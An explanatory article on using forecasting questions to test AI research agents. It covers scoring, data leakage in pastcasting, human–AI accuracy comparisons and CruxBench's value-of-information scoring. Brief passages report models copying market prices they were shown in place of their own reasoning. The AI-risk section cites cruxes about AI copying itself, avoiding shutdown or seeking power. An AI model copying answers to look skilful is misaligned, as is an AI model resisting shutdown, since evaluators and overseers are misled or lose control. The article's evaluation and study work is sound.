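# Forecasting questions as a test of reasoning in AI research agents: key assumptions and conditional predictions

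## Why forecasting questions are used to test research agents

A forecasting question asks about an event whose outcome the forecaster does not yet know, and it comes with written rules for deciding the answer. People answer these questions for money on prediction markets and for points on websites such as Metaculus. In the 2020s, AI researchers began using them to test language models, and then research agents, which are language models that search, read and reason over many steps before answering. Most of these tests require only a probability. In a newer kind, the forecaster must identify the assumption the prediction depends on most, or say how the prediction would change if some condition held or someone took some action. People who have to act on forecasts want this information, but it is much harder to grade because graders can't determine which assumption mattered most from, for example,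 whether a recession happened.

### From question to score

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents FABench, a set of 287 forecasting questions. A simple example, posed as of 1 July 2026, asks whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. Under the question's rules, the answer comes from the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August. Anyone can read off the answer once the release is out, a step forecasters call resolution.

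Most questions need more careful wording. For example, "Will the US be in recession within two years?" depends on what counts as a recession. Newspapers often use the term for two consecutive quarters of falling output. US economists usually defer to a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organization, which also considers employment, income and spending and announces its finding months afterwards. The two definitions gave different results in 2022, when figures published that summer showed two consecutive quarters of falling output but the committee did not declare a recession. The question writer therefore has to choose a definition, set a closing date and say how the question will be resolved if the committee has not announced a finding by then.

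Even careful question writers make mistakes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions and resolve them some months later. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions by hand and found three with no valid answer and four that the agents had resolved wrongly. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has had to annul about 8% of them.

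The bots that Metaculus runs show how an agent turns a question into a probability. Each bot first searches for recent news. It then writes down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could turn out No and one way it could turn out Yes. Its instructions are to lean towards the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly. The bot runs this forecasting step five times, ending each run with a probability, and submits a combination of the five.

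Commercial agents do more at each stage. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* follows one, made by FutureSearch, as it forecasts whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US will halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the agent had started three subagents, each assigned part of the research. After five minutes and 212 sources, it put the probability at 7%. It reasoned that a halving would require a remedy for more than 200 viruses, quick passage through trials, wide take-up for a mild illness, and data good enough to show the fall.

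Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). An agent that puts the chance of a recession at 30% scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if none comes and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if one does. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability it states, events given that probability happen about that often. For example, events it puts at 30% should happen about 30% of the time.

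### What evaluators like about the format

A language model may have seen the answer to an exam question in training, but its training data cannot contain the outcome of an event that has not happened yet, such as whether the US will be in recession two years from now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes this case for ForecastBench, a rolling set of questions about open events. Forecasts are also graded against what actually happens, so no panel of judges has to agree on what a good answer looks like.

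Forecasting questions also test the work an agent does between reading a question and answering it. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an overview of the platform's AI tests, lists the skills involved as information retrieval, world modelling and judgement under uncertainty. Some evidence suggests that scores track this work. Wang and colleagues ran eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with up to 100 tool calls and one forecast per question. All eight did better with search. The number of pages a model read correlated strongly with its gain (a rank correlation of 0.83), while its accuracy without tools correlated only weakly (0.24). When Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting in early 2026, all eight did better at the higher setting. Bosse and colleagues got a smaller gain by having agents split questions into sub-questions, which lowered the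 Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132.

But an agent can do well with very little research. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and still scored within a point of the leader on a 100-point scale.

### How later knowledge gets in

The cleanest test is to ask an agent about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. This takes months, so researchers often use pastcasting instead, where they ask about events that have already resolved and give the agent only evidence from before then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes how this can go wrong. Sometimes the fact that a question is being asked reveals its answer. For example, in 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If an agent gets this question in 2025 and realises that the answer is already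 known, it can deduce that the answer is No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

A more general problem is that a model may remember outcomes from its training data. Paleka and colleagues advise against relying on the cutoff dates that developers publish for this data. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the date and place of a presidential summit in November 2023 once its instructions mentioned a later cutoff, though it may have guessed from earlier reports. Telling a model to pretend it does not know an outcome also fails, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses.

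Even a faint memory of what happened can make a forecasting score misleading. Suppose an agent would have given a 30% chance of a recession that never came, but memory of later news moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 15%. Its Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.0225. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that if memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the squared error shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)², so moving halfway removes three quarters of the error. The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that this cannot establish whether memory affected the scores. Four of the five flagship models they examined failed the check on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have remembered the outcomes. They failed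 because they had more information about the period close to the end of their training data.

Search can also leak later information, even though most pastcasting systems set the search engine to return only pages from before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested that filter on about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus. Google returned at least one page with a major leak for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave the answer outright for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A missile tracker first published in 2017, for example, included launches up to 2023, and an old article had a sidebar of new headlines. El Lahib and colleagues then gave the pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 93 of the questions for which Google had revealed the answer. With clean pages, the model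 scored 0.242 (lower is better), practically the same as with no pages. With pages that held a major leak or the answer itself, it scored 0.108, so practically all its gain from searching on those questions came from the leaks.

Better filters reduce leakage. Wang and colleagues had a separate model read every web page without seeing the question and withhold any page with content that was undatable or from after the cutoff, which removed 16% of pages. Bench to the Future 2, another pastcasting set, uses pages saved while each question was still open. Most filters still miss some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for pastcasting tests, filters search results, but in a sample of 10,000 results that had passed its filter, 1.37% still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If such leaks fell at random, an agent that saw fifty results would see at least one leak about half the time, although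 many of the leaked facts would be irrelevant to its question.

Even when an agent cannot look up the outcome, it can copy an existing forecast instead of reasoning. Many questions come from prediction markets, where the market price is a good forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* repeats a finding by ForecastBench's managers that when GPT-4.5 saw market forecasts in its prompt, its answers correlated with them at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

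### Accuracy in 2026

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, still beat the best model on ForecastBench. That model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The top entry came from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41 for the difference from the superforecasters), with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets. These entries may combine several models with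 search and extra training, so the results apply to whole pipelines and provide little evidence about any one model at a known level of reasoning.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which the forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research on superforecasting has found that teams do better. The institute concedes that the human data are old and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also complains that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a database, and that nobody has examined whether the leading systems copy market prices. It cites a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve rate decisions, in which an AI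 system matched the market and said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Metaculus avoids the problem of the ageing baseline because its professionals and bots answer the same new questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus's report on the spring season, says that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question on 99 shared questions. The points measure the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened, so this gap is roughly that between 50.6% and 50%. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.247). A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. The professionals did better in the individual rankings, taking nine of the top ten places. The ten best-placed bot makers who replied to a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, all of which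 are older than the strongest models of December 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals ahead by 0.26 points in the summer season, with six of the top ten places.

Samples of this size are too small to show firmly who leads, and the gap is small either way. In August, the forecaster Robert de Neufville retracted his claim from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he counted five AI agents in the top ten of Metaculus's summer cup. He works with one of the companies that build these agents.

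### What one accuracy number leaves out

If an agent gives a 30% chance on the recession question and no recession comes, it scores 0.09, which is respectable. It may have studied credit conditions, hiring and the Federal Reserve's plans, or it may only have counted past recessions. Twelve US recessions began between 1946 and 2024, and at that rate a two-year window has about a 30% chance of including the start of one. A forecaster who gives that figure every year without reading the news will be decently calibrated for decades.

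Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the better-calibrated forecast is less useful. Two forecasters estimate the probability that each of 100 cardinals will become pope. The first gives every cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated. The second gives 10% to each of five front runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast is less well calibrated but much more useful. It also gets a better Brier score, but the difference is small (0.0085 versus 0.0099, where lower is better).

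A forecaster can score well just by copying the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what this would earn on ForecastBench's market questions, where the benchmark supplies the price. The copier gets 70.9 on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that constant answers of 50% earn 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all the skill suggested by the higher score came from the prompt.

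Luck also affects scores, since each question, as Bosse and colleagues note, yields only one Yes or No from a range of possibilities. Suppose that events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and that one forecaster says 70% and another 60%. The första forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 per question on average, but on any single question it is either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. It takes about 340 independent questions before the expected gap reaches twice its standard error. Real questions are also far from independent. Unemployment, interest rates, company defaults and perhaps an election all depend on whether a recession comes, so an agent that bets everything on one answer has a fair chance of ranking first for a season.

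Agents can reach the same answer through different reasoning. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding and Guo, 2026), four agents forecast 104 football matches. All four picked the same result in 92% of the matches, but one agent cited the betting market in 12% of its forecasts and another cited it in all of them. Wang and colleagues read their agents' research records and found mistakes that can't be seen in an average score, such as applying one commemorative coin's production schedule to another coin. On about a quarter of their questions, the models did worse on average than a flat 50% forecast, with or without search.

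### One question asked three ways

Asking a forecasting question in a different form can reveal more of the agent's reasoning. The table shows the recession question in its plain form and two others. An assumption-tracing question asks which premises or uncertain facts a prediction depends on most, and a conditional question asks for the probability of one event given another.

| Version | Wording | Reasoning steps |
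|---|---|---|
| Plain | Will the US be in recession within two years? | Settle what counts as a recession; find how often recessions come; gather current evidence; weigh it and state a probability |
| Assumption-tracing | Which assumptions does your forecast of a US recession within two years depend on most? | All of the above, then: list the premises behind the forecast; judge how uncertain each one is; work out how far the forecast would move if it proved false; rank them |
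| Conditional | If the Federal Reserve cuts its policy rate by at least one percentage point in the next six months, how likely is a US recession within two years? | The plain steps, then: suppose the cut has happened; infer what else would probably be true in that case; revise the forecast for those changes and leave unrelated evidence alone |

To rank the assumptions in the second version, an agent must judge both how much each one would change the forecast and how uncertain it is. A collapse of the banking system would make a recession nearly certain, but an agent that thinks a collapse very unlikely would learn little on average from finding out whether the banks are sound. Whether employers keep hiring is much more uncertain, and news about it could change the forecast a good deal. The value of information is the measure that combines the two judgements. No market quotes a price for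 "the assumption that matters most", so the agent has less to copy. Two years later, a grader will know whether a recession came but will still need some other way to decide whether the agent named the right assumption.

The conditional version resolves only if the Federal Reserve makes the cut. If it does not, a prediction market refunds the bets and the forecast is not scored. The question is also easy to misread. Central banks tend to cut quickly when the economy is already weakening, so a large cut is a bad sign even if the cut itself helps. An agent has to notice whether the question is about what a cut would indicate about the economy or what effect it would have.

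AI systems that do well on ordinary forecasting questions may not do well on conditional ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions on AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not entirely understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but still placed AI below the best superforecasters on conditional questions. They would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

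## Which assumption would move a forecast most

The phrase "key assumption" has several senses, and an assumption can be key in one but irrelevant in another. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a US recession within two years at 30%. It assumes that the government will keep publishing employment and output figures, which the committee that dates recessions could hardly work without. The forecast depends on this assumption, but almost nobody doubts it, so confirming it would leave the forecast at 30%.

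Others mean the least certain premise in the argument. An agent might assume in its notes that consumer confidence will stay low until spring, and give that about even odds. But if it also thinks that people's answers to confidence surveys have little to do with what they spend, it will forecast 30% whatever the surveys show.

Someone deciding what to watch or research next usually wants an assumption that would change the forecast if it turned out to be true or false. Forecasters use the word "crux" for the question of whether such an assumption holds. For the recession forecast, a plausible crux is whether US employers will cut more jobs than they add over the next six months.

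Some premises that shift a forecast still make poor cruxes because no later event can settle them. For example, the choice between two definitions of a recession can change the forecast, but nothing that happens later will show which definition is right.

### Value of information

The value of information, which decision theorists worked out in the 1960s, gives graders a way to rank cruxes. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use it to test language models, and they define it as

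VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

Here p is the forecaster's current probability for the main question, and q is the probability that the crux resolves Yes. The forecaster would move to p₁ on learning that the crux resolved Yes, and to p₀ on learning that it resolved No. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty: H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). It is measured in bits and runs from 0, when the forecaster is certain, to 1, when the forecaster is at 50%. The formula gives the forecaster's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the crux resolves.

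The four probabilities must satisfy p = qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀. An agent that expects its forecast to average 35% after it learns whether the assumption holds should already forecast 35%.

Suppose the agent sees a 50% chance that employers will cut jobs overall. It would raise its recession forecast from 30% to 40% if they do and lower it to 20% if they don't. The forecast's entropy is 0.881 bits at 30%, 0.971 at 40% and 0.722 at 20%. The last two average 0.846, so learning whether employers cut jobs would reduce the entropy by about 0.035 bits on average. Learning whether there is a recession would remove all 0.881 bits, so the jobs question provides about 4% of the maximum reduction.

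A more dramatic crux is whether one of the country's largest banks will fail in the next six months. The agent gives this a 2% probability. A failure would raise its forecast to 90%, and no failure would lower it to about 28.8%. A bank failure would move the forecast six times as far as job cuts would, but this crux is worth about 0.023 bits, a third less than the jobs question.

The formula gives zero for the premises in the opening examples. If the agent is certain that the government will keep publishing its figures, then q is 1 and p₁ equals p, so the premise removes no uncertainty. The confidence survey is equally likely to go either way, but p₁ and p₀ are both 30%, so its result wouldn't change the forecast.

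A small change in one probability can alter the ranking. If the agent thought a bank failure 3% likely instead of 2%, that crux would be worth 0.036 bits and would rank above the jobs question. Few forecasters can tell a 2% risk from a 3% risk, so an agent that names the bank may be reasoning just as well as one that names jobs. The best choice also depends on the forecast's purpose. An analyst choosing what to track this month should probably follow hiring, while a regulator drawing up emergency plans has good reason to think about the bank.

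### Rival measures

Entropy is only one way to measure how useful an answer is. *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) compares the measures psychologists have used to judge whether people ask good questions. The table applies four of these measures, and a fifth that Dai and colleagues calculate, to the two recession cruxes.

| Measure | What it averages over the possible answers | Job cuts | Bank failure |
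|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Fall in entropy | 0.035 bits | 0.023 bits |
| Impact | Size of the change in the forecast | 10 points | 2.4 points |
| Squared change | Square of the change in the forecast | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Probability gain | Rise in the chance of guessing the outcome correctly | 0 | 1.6 points |
| Diagnosticity | How many times likelier the answer is under one outcome than under the other | 1.63 | 1.46 |

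Squared change is the amount by which learning the answer should improve the forecaster's Brier score. If an agent's probabilities are right, learning the answer to the jobs question would lower its expected score from 0.21 to 0.20.

Probability gain reverses the order. Whether the jobs question moves the forecast to 40% or 20%, the agent's best single guess is still "no recession", so the question cannot improve that guess, whereas a bank failure would change it. This measure suits someone who must act on one guess, such as a doctor who can order only one test before choosing a treatment, but it discards too much information for someone who will use the probability itself.

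Nelson argues against measuring a question's usefulness by its diagnosticity, which many psychologists had treated as the only proper standard. An answer that would rule out one of the possibilities has infinite diagnosticity, however unlikely that answer is. If a bank failure made a recession certain, asking whether the bank will fail would be infinitely useful by this measure, even if the chance of failure were one in a billion. Nelson also ran an experiment in which people's judgements of which questions were useful strongly contradicted the measure's predictions.

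### Cruxes in a dispute about AI risk

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute applied the value of information to human forecasters before anyone tested models with it. In spring 2023 they brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The median initial forecast was 0.10% among the eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 25% among the eleven concerned participants, all experts in the field. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports medians of 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. The team later published the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

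Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The researchers therefore asked participants for cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030. They illustrate the strength of the better ones with two made-up forecasters. A concerned forecaster starts at 25% and has a crux with a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the forecast drops to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. A sceptic starts at 1% and has a crux with the same 20% chance. If it comes true, the forecast rises to 3.37%, and if not, it drops to 0.41%. The entropy formula gives the concerned forecaster's crux about 5% of the maximum value and the sceptic's about 9%. The sceptic's crux scores higher, though it moves the forecast by a couple of points at most, because the sceptic had much less uncertainty to remove.

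A question can be a crux for one person without helping two people agree, so Rosenberg and colleagues also estimated how far each answer would shrink the gap between the two sides. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do such things as copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the median pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%, after the typical sceptic had worked for about eighty hours and the typical concerned participant for about thirty. The researchers point out that a small reduction is partly to be expected, since people who knew of a near-term question that would settle their dispute would already disagree less.

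The two sides also had different cruxes. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could align AI with human intentions. The sceptics' were about whether lethal technologies would appear or AI systems would harmfully seek power. Near-term economic effects, though a staple of public debate, were weak cruxes for both. One strong crux for both was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Such a change would not cause a catastrophe, but it would suggest that forecasters had learned something important. Value of information measures how much a forecaster would learn from an event, so an event can have a high value without causing the outcome.

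*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a companion project, tested whether people can produce better cruxes by setting out to find them. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their view of the risk that AI causes human extinction, and turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. The question writers adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was close to certain. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their forecasts. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The best question from the interviews, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response to them, scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform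 question.

The factor of nine is a rough figure because it comes from eight raters. A deeper weakness of both studies is that they rely on people's guesses about their own future opinions. A sceptic may say that a finding by METR would triple their estimate of the risk and then, when the finding comes, think of reasons why it does not count. Nobody can check until the questions resolve, in 2030 or later.

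### How CruxBench scores a model's cruxes

Dai and colleagues found a way to use past changes of opinion on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event occurs. A price of 30 cents means that traders collectively give the event about a 30% chance. If a model proposes a crux that resolves at a known time, we can see how far traders moved by comparing the prices just before and just after.

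The researchers started with all 108,101 markets in a snapshot of the site from 25 March 2026. They removed markets that were about sports, cryptocurrency or weather, had little trading, or lasted less than 60 days. They also removed near-duplicates, such as the same event with a different deadline, and periods when traders were already almost sure of the outcome. This left 293 main questions.

Each question had a randomly chosen window of up to 30 days after 1 September 2025. Each model saw the question and up to ten news articles from before the window opened, then wrote one Yes-or-No crux that would resolve inside the window. Its instructions did not allow repeating the main question with an earlier deadline.

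The eight models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all older than the strongest models of December 2026. They ran at their providers' default settings, with a limit of 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and no web search. The test therefore measures what a model can do with a short briefing. A research agent that could read for an hour might do better.

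A separate agent then worked out whether each crux had come true and when, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to ten news searches per crux. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the times and gave the same time to cruxes that depended on the same event. If the event in a crux never happened, the crux normally resolved No at its deadline. Human reviewers checked a sample of about 20 cruxes per model and agreed with the agent on both the answer and the date in 92.6% of cases. A crux that the agent could not resolve scored zero, so vague questions did not improve a model's score.

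To reduce noise, Dai and colleagues averaged the market price over the 24 hours before the crux resolved and the 24 hours after. They also gave little weight to price changes that occurred on very low trading volume.

### Scoring with half the information missing

The researchers had the price before the crux resolved (p) and the price afterwards. The formula for value of information also requires the probability of the crux and the price traders would have set if the crux had gone the other way. When employers cut jobs, nobody can observe how likely traders would have thought a recession was if employers had kept hiring.

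Dai and colleagues get round this by averaging a quantity that needs only the two observed prices. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the price moves from p to p′,

KL = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

In the recession example, job cuts raise the forecast from 30% to 40%. The KL divergence is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.7), or 0.0326 bits. If employers keep hiring and the forecast falls to 20%, the divergence is 0.0371 bits. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 0.035 bits, which equals the value of information from the full formula.

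This works for any crux. A little algebra shows that the fall in entropy after an answer equals the KL divergence plus an extra term:

H(p) − H(p′) = KL + (p′ − p) log₂(p/(1 − p))

The extra term is the change in the forecast multiplied by a number that depends only on the starting forecast. In the example, that number is −1.22, so the term is −0.122 if the forecast rises by ten points and +0.122 if it falls by ten. The term always averages to zero over the possible answers, because a sound forecast rises as much as it falls on average. The average KL divergence therefore equals the average fall in entropy, which is the value of information. Nelson had also noted that the two measures can differ for a particular answer but are equal when averaged over a question's possible answers.

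So if a model proposes cruxes for many markets, some will turn out Yes and some No, in proportion to their real chances, and the average KL divergence will approach the average value of the model's cruxes without anyone having to estimate q. This only works if market prices have no predictable drift. Dai and colleagues checked this on 2,088 pairs of prices and found that, at every starting level, the average later price was within one percentage point of the starting price.

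The method cannot grade a single crux, because a crux's value is its average score across possible outcomes, and only one outcome occurs. For example, the bank question would score 1.15 bits if a large bank failed, over thirty times the score for job cuts. In the other 98% of cases, it would score 0.0005 bits and look worthless. Its value is the average of the two scores weighted by probability, 0.023 bits.

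Averaging the fall in entropy would also give the right answer in the long run. Dai and colleagues prefer KL divergence because it is usually less noisy when updates are small, and because it does not give a negative score to news that makes people less sure. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%, entropy rises by 0.53 bits, which would count as a loss of information, but the KL divergence is positive, at 0.74 bits.

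### What the models scored

Dai and colleagues compared the models with two reference points. One is the average KL divergence over every hour in the window, which is what a crux would score if it resolved at a random time. The other is the largest KL divergence at any hour in the window, which someone could find only with hindsight.

| | Average KL divergence (bits) | 95% interval | Average fall in entropy (bits) |
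|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 | 0.011 |
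| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 | 0.199 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as much as random timing, but only an eighth as much as choosing the best moment in hindsight would have. No model could reach that score, because many of the largest price moves came from surprises or noise. Only the top three models beat random timing at the usual 5% significance level.

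More capable models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.90 between their scores and Epoch AI's capability index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Models that wrote better cruxes also tended to forecast the main questions better, with a correlation of 0.76 when Dai and colleagues measured forecasting by Brier score. But they tested only eight models, which differ in more than ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data end in September 2021 and those of Claude Opus 4.6 in August 2025, so the stronger models also knew more about the world in which the questions arose. Ten news articles would make up for only part of that difference in knowledge.

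The ranking is also less certain than the correlation suggests. The table's two columns of scores estimate the same quantity, so they should agree in the long run. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first in both, but when models are ranked by the fall in entropy, GPT-3.5 Turbo comes fourth and GPT-5.4 sixth, and no model does significantly better than random timing.

Even with KL divergence, the evidence for the other two leaders is weak. Dai and colleagues ran eight one-sided tests against random timing without correcting for multiple testing. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by eight, giving about 0.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 passed at 5% but not at 1%, so they would fail the corrected test. Claude Opus 4.6 passed at 1% and might still pass.

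### The Louvre jewels

In October 2025 thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, and Polymarket traders bet on whether any would be returned by 31 December. The evaluation window opened on 21 October. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether French police would publicly identify or arrest at least one suspect by mid-November. Questions from four other models were also about an arrest, and some included alternatives such as a formal charge. DeepSeek-V3.1's question was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged.

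On 25 October the authorities announced two arrests, and the price rose from about 24% to 43%. The five cruxes that an arrest alone could resolve each scored 0.135 bits. The charges followed four days later, when traders already took them for granted, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. Llama-3.1-8B asked whether the police would recover any jewels within the window, and GPT-3.5 Turbo asked whether any would appear on the market. Neither happened, so both cruxes resolved No at their deadlines, when the price was hardly moving, and scored close to zero.

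DeepSeek's question was almost the same as Claude's. The two scored 0.92 on a standard measure of text similarity, where identical texts score 1. Small differences in wording were common across the benchmark. When two models wrote very similar cruxes that both contained a numerical threshold, they chose different thresholds 84% of the time. Some of these choices show skill, since a good crux should set its threshold at the point that separates the uncertain outcomes. But DeepSeek identified much the same uncertainty as Claude, and a human reader would probably rate the two questions nearly equal for insight.

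### Insight or timing

Once a crux has resolved, its score depends only on which market it belongs to and when it resolved. In the Louvre case, a question about the weather in Paris that resolved at the moment of the arrests would also have scored 0.135 bits. The instructions discourage irrelevant questions, but the score does not penalise them.

Another case shows that a weak crux can score well. Traders were betting on whether NewJeans, a pop group in a contract dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. On 12 November, news broke that the group would return to the label, and the price jumped. Llama-3.3-70B's crux was whether the group or its members would make any public statement about their plans that month. A statement that they were leaving for good would also have counted as Yes, so a trader would have learned very little from the Yes alone. The crux still scored 0.50 bits,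 the same as GPT-5.4's more specific crux about talks on restarting group activities. Claude Opus 4.6's crux, whether the group would appeal against a court ruling, was sensible but scored only 0.05 bits.

A single case worth 0.50 bits adds 0.0017 to a model's average score over 293 questions. That is about an eighth of GPT-5.4's score and more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

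Other news can move a price in the 48 hours around a crux. The comparison with random timing accounts for the average effect of such news, but important events tend to fall on the same days. A model whose cruxes were always about the next scheduled court hearing or central bank meeting would beat random timing even if it was poor at identifying which outcomes mattered. Predicting when news will arrive is useful in forecasting, but it is a different skill from identifying which assumption a forecast depends on.

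The timing rule can also give good cruxes low scores. About 64% of the cruxes resolved No only because the deadline passed without the event. If a company has promised a merger by the end of the month and nothing has happened by the 25th, traders will already have lowered their estimates. The price then barely changes in the hours around the deadline, so the crux scores almost nothing, even if traders learned a great deal from the silence over the preceding weeks. An analyst choosing what to watch would want the score to include everything learned since the start.

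### Whether the cruxes help a forecaster

Dai and colleagues also ran a test that depends on the content of the crux. They asked three smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5 Mini, to forecast the main questions from the news articles alone, and then again after being given one resolved crux with its answer. This deliberately leaks a fact from the future, so any improvement must come from the crux.

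With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, the average Brier score fell from 0.198 to 0.176. That is a substantial gain from a single fact, about as large as the expected gain from forecasting 35% instead of 50% for an event with a 35% chance. An irrelevant question, such as one about the weather, could not have produced it. Cruxes from all eight models improved the score at least a little.

This test agrees less closely with the market scores. Across the eight models, the correlation between a model's market score and the resulting forecasting accuracy was 0.65, which with so few models falls just short of significance at the 5% level. The clearest exception is GPT-5.4, which came third on the market score but whose cruxes helped the forecasters only modestly. Dai and colleagues read these cruxes and found that many of the high-scoring ones were about announcements and statements of intent, which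 move prices on the day but are weaker evidence of the final outcome.

The researchers also compared the answers to the cruxes with the outcomes of the main questions. When the main question resolved Yes, 32.4% of its cruxes had also resolved Yes, compared with 29.5% when it resolved No. This difference is not statistically significant. It was larger for each of the three strongest models, at 11 or 12 points, but not significant for any one of them. These figures probably understate how informative the cruxes are, because they pool cruxes where a Yes makes the main event more likely with cruxes where a Yes makes it less likely, and the two kinds partly cancel out. For example, a Yes to whether a court will block a merger makes the merger less likely.

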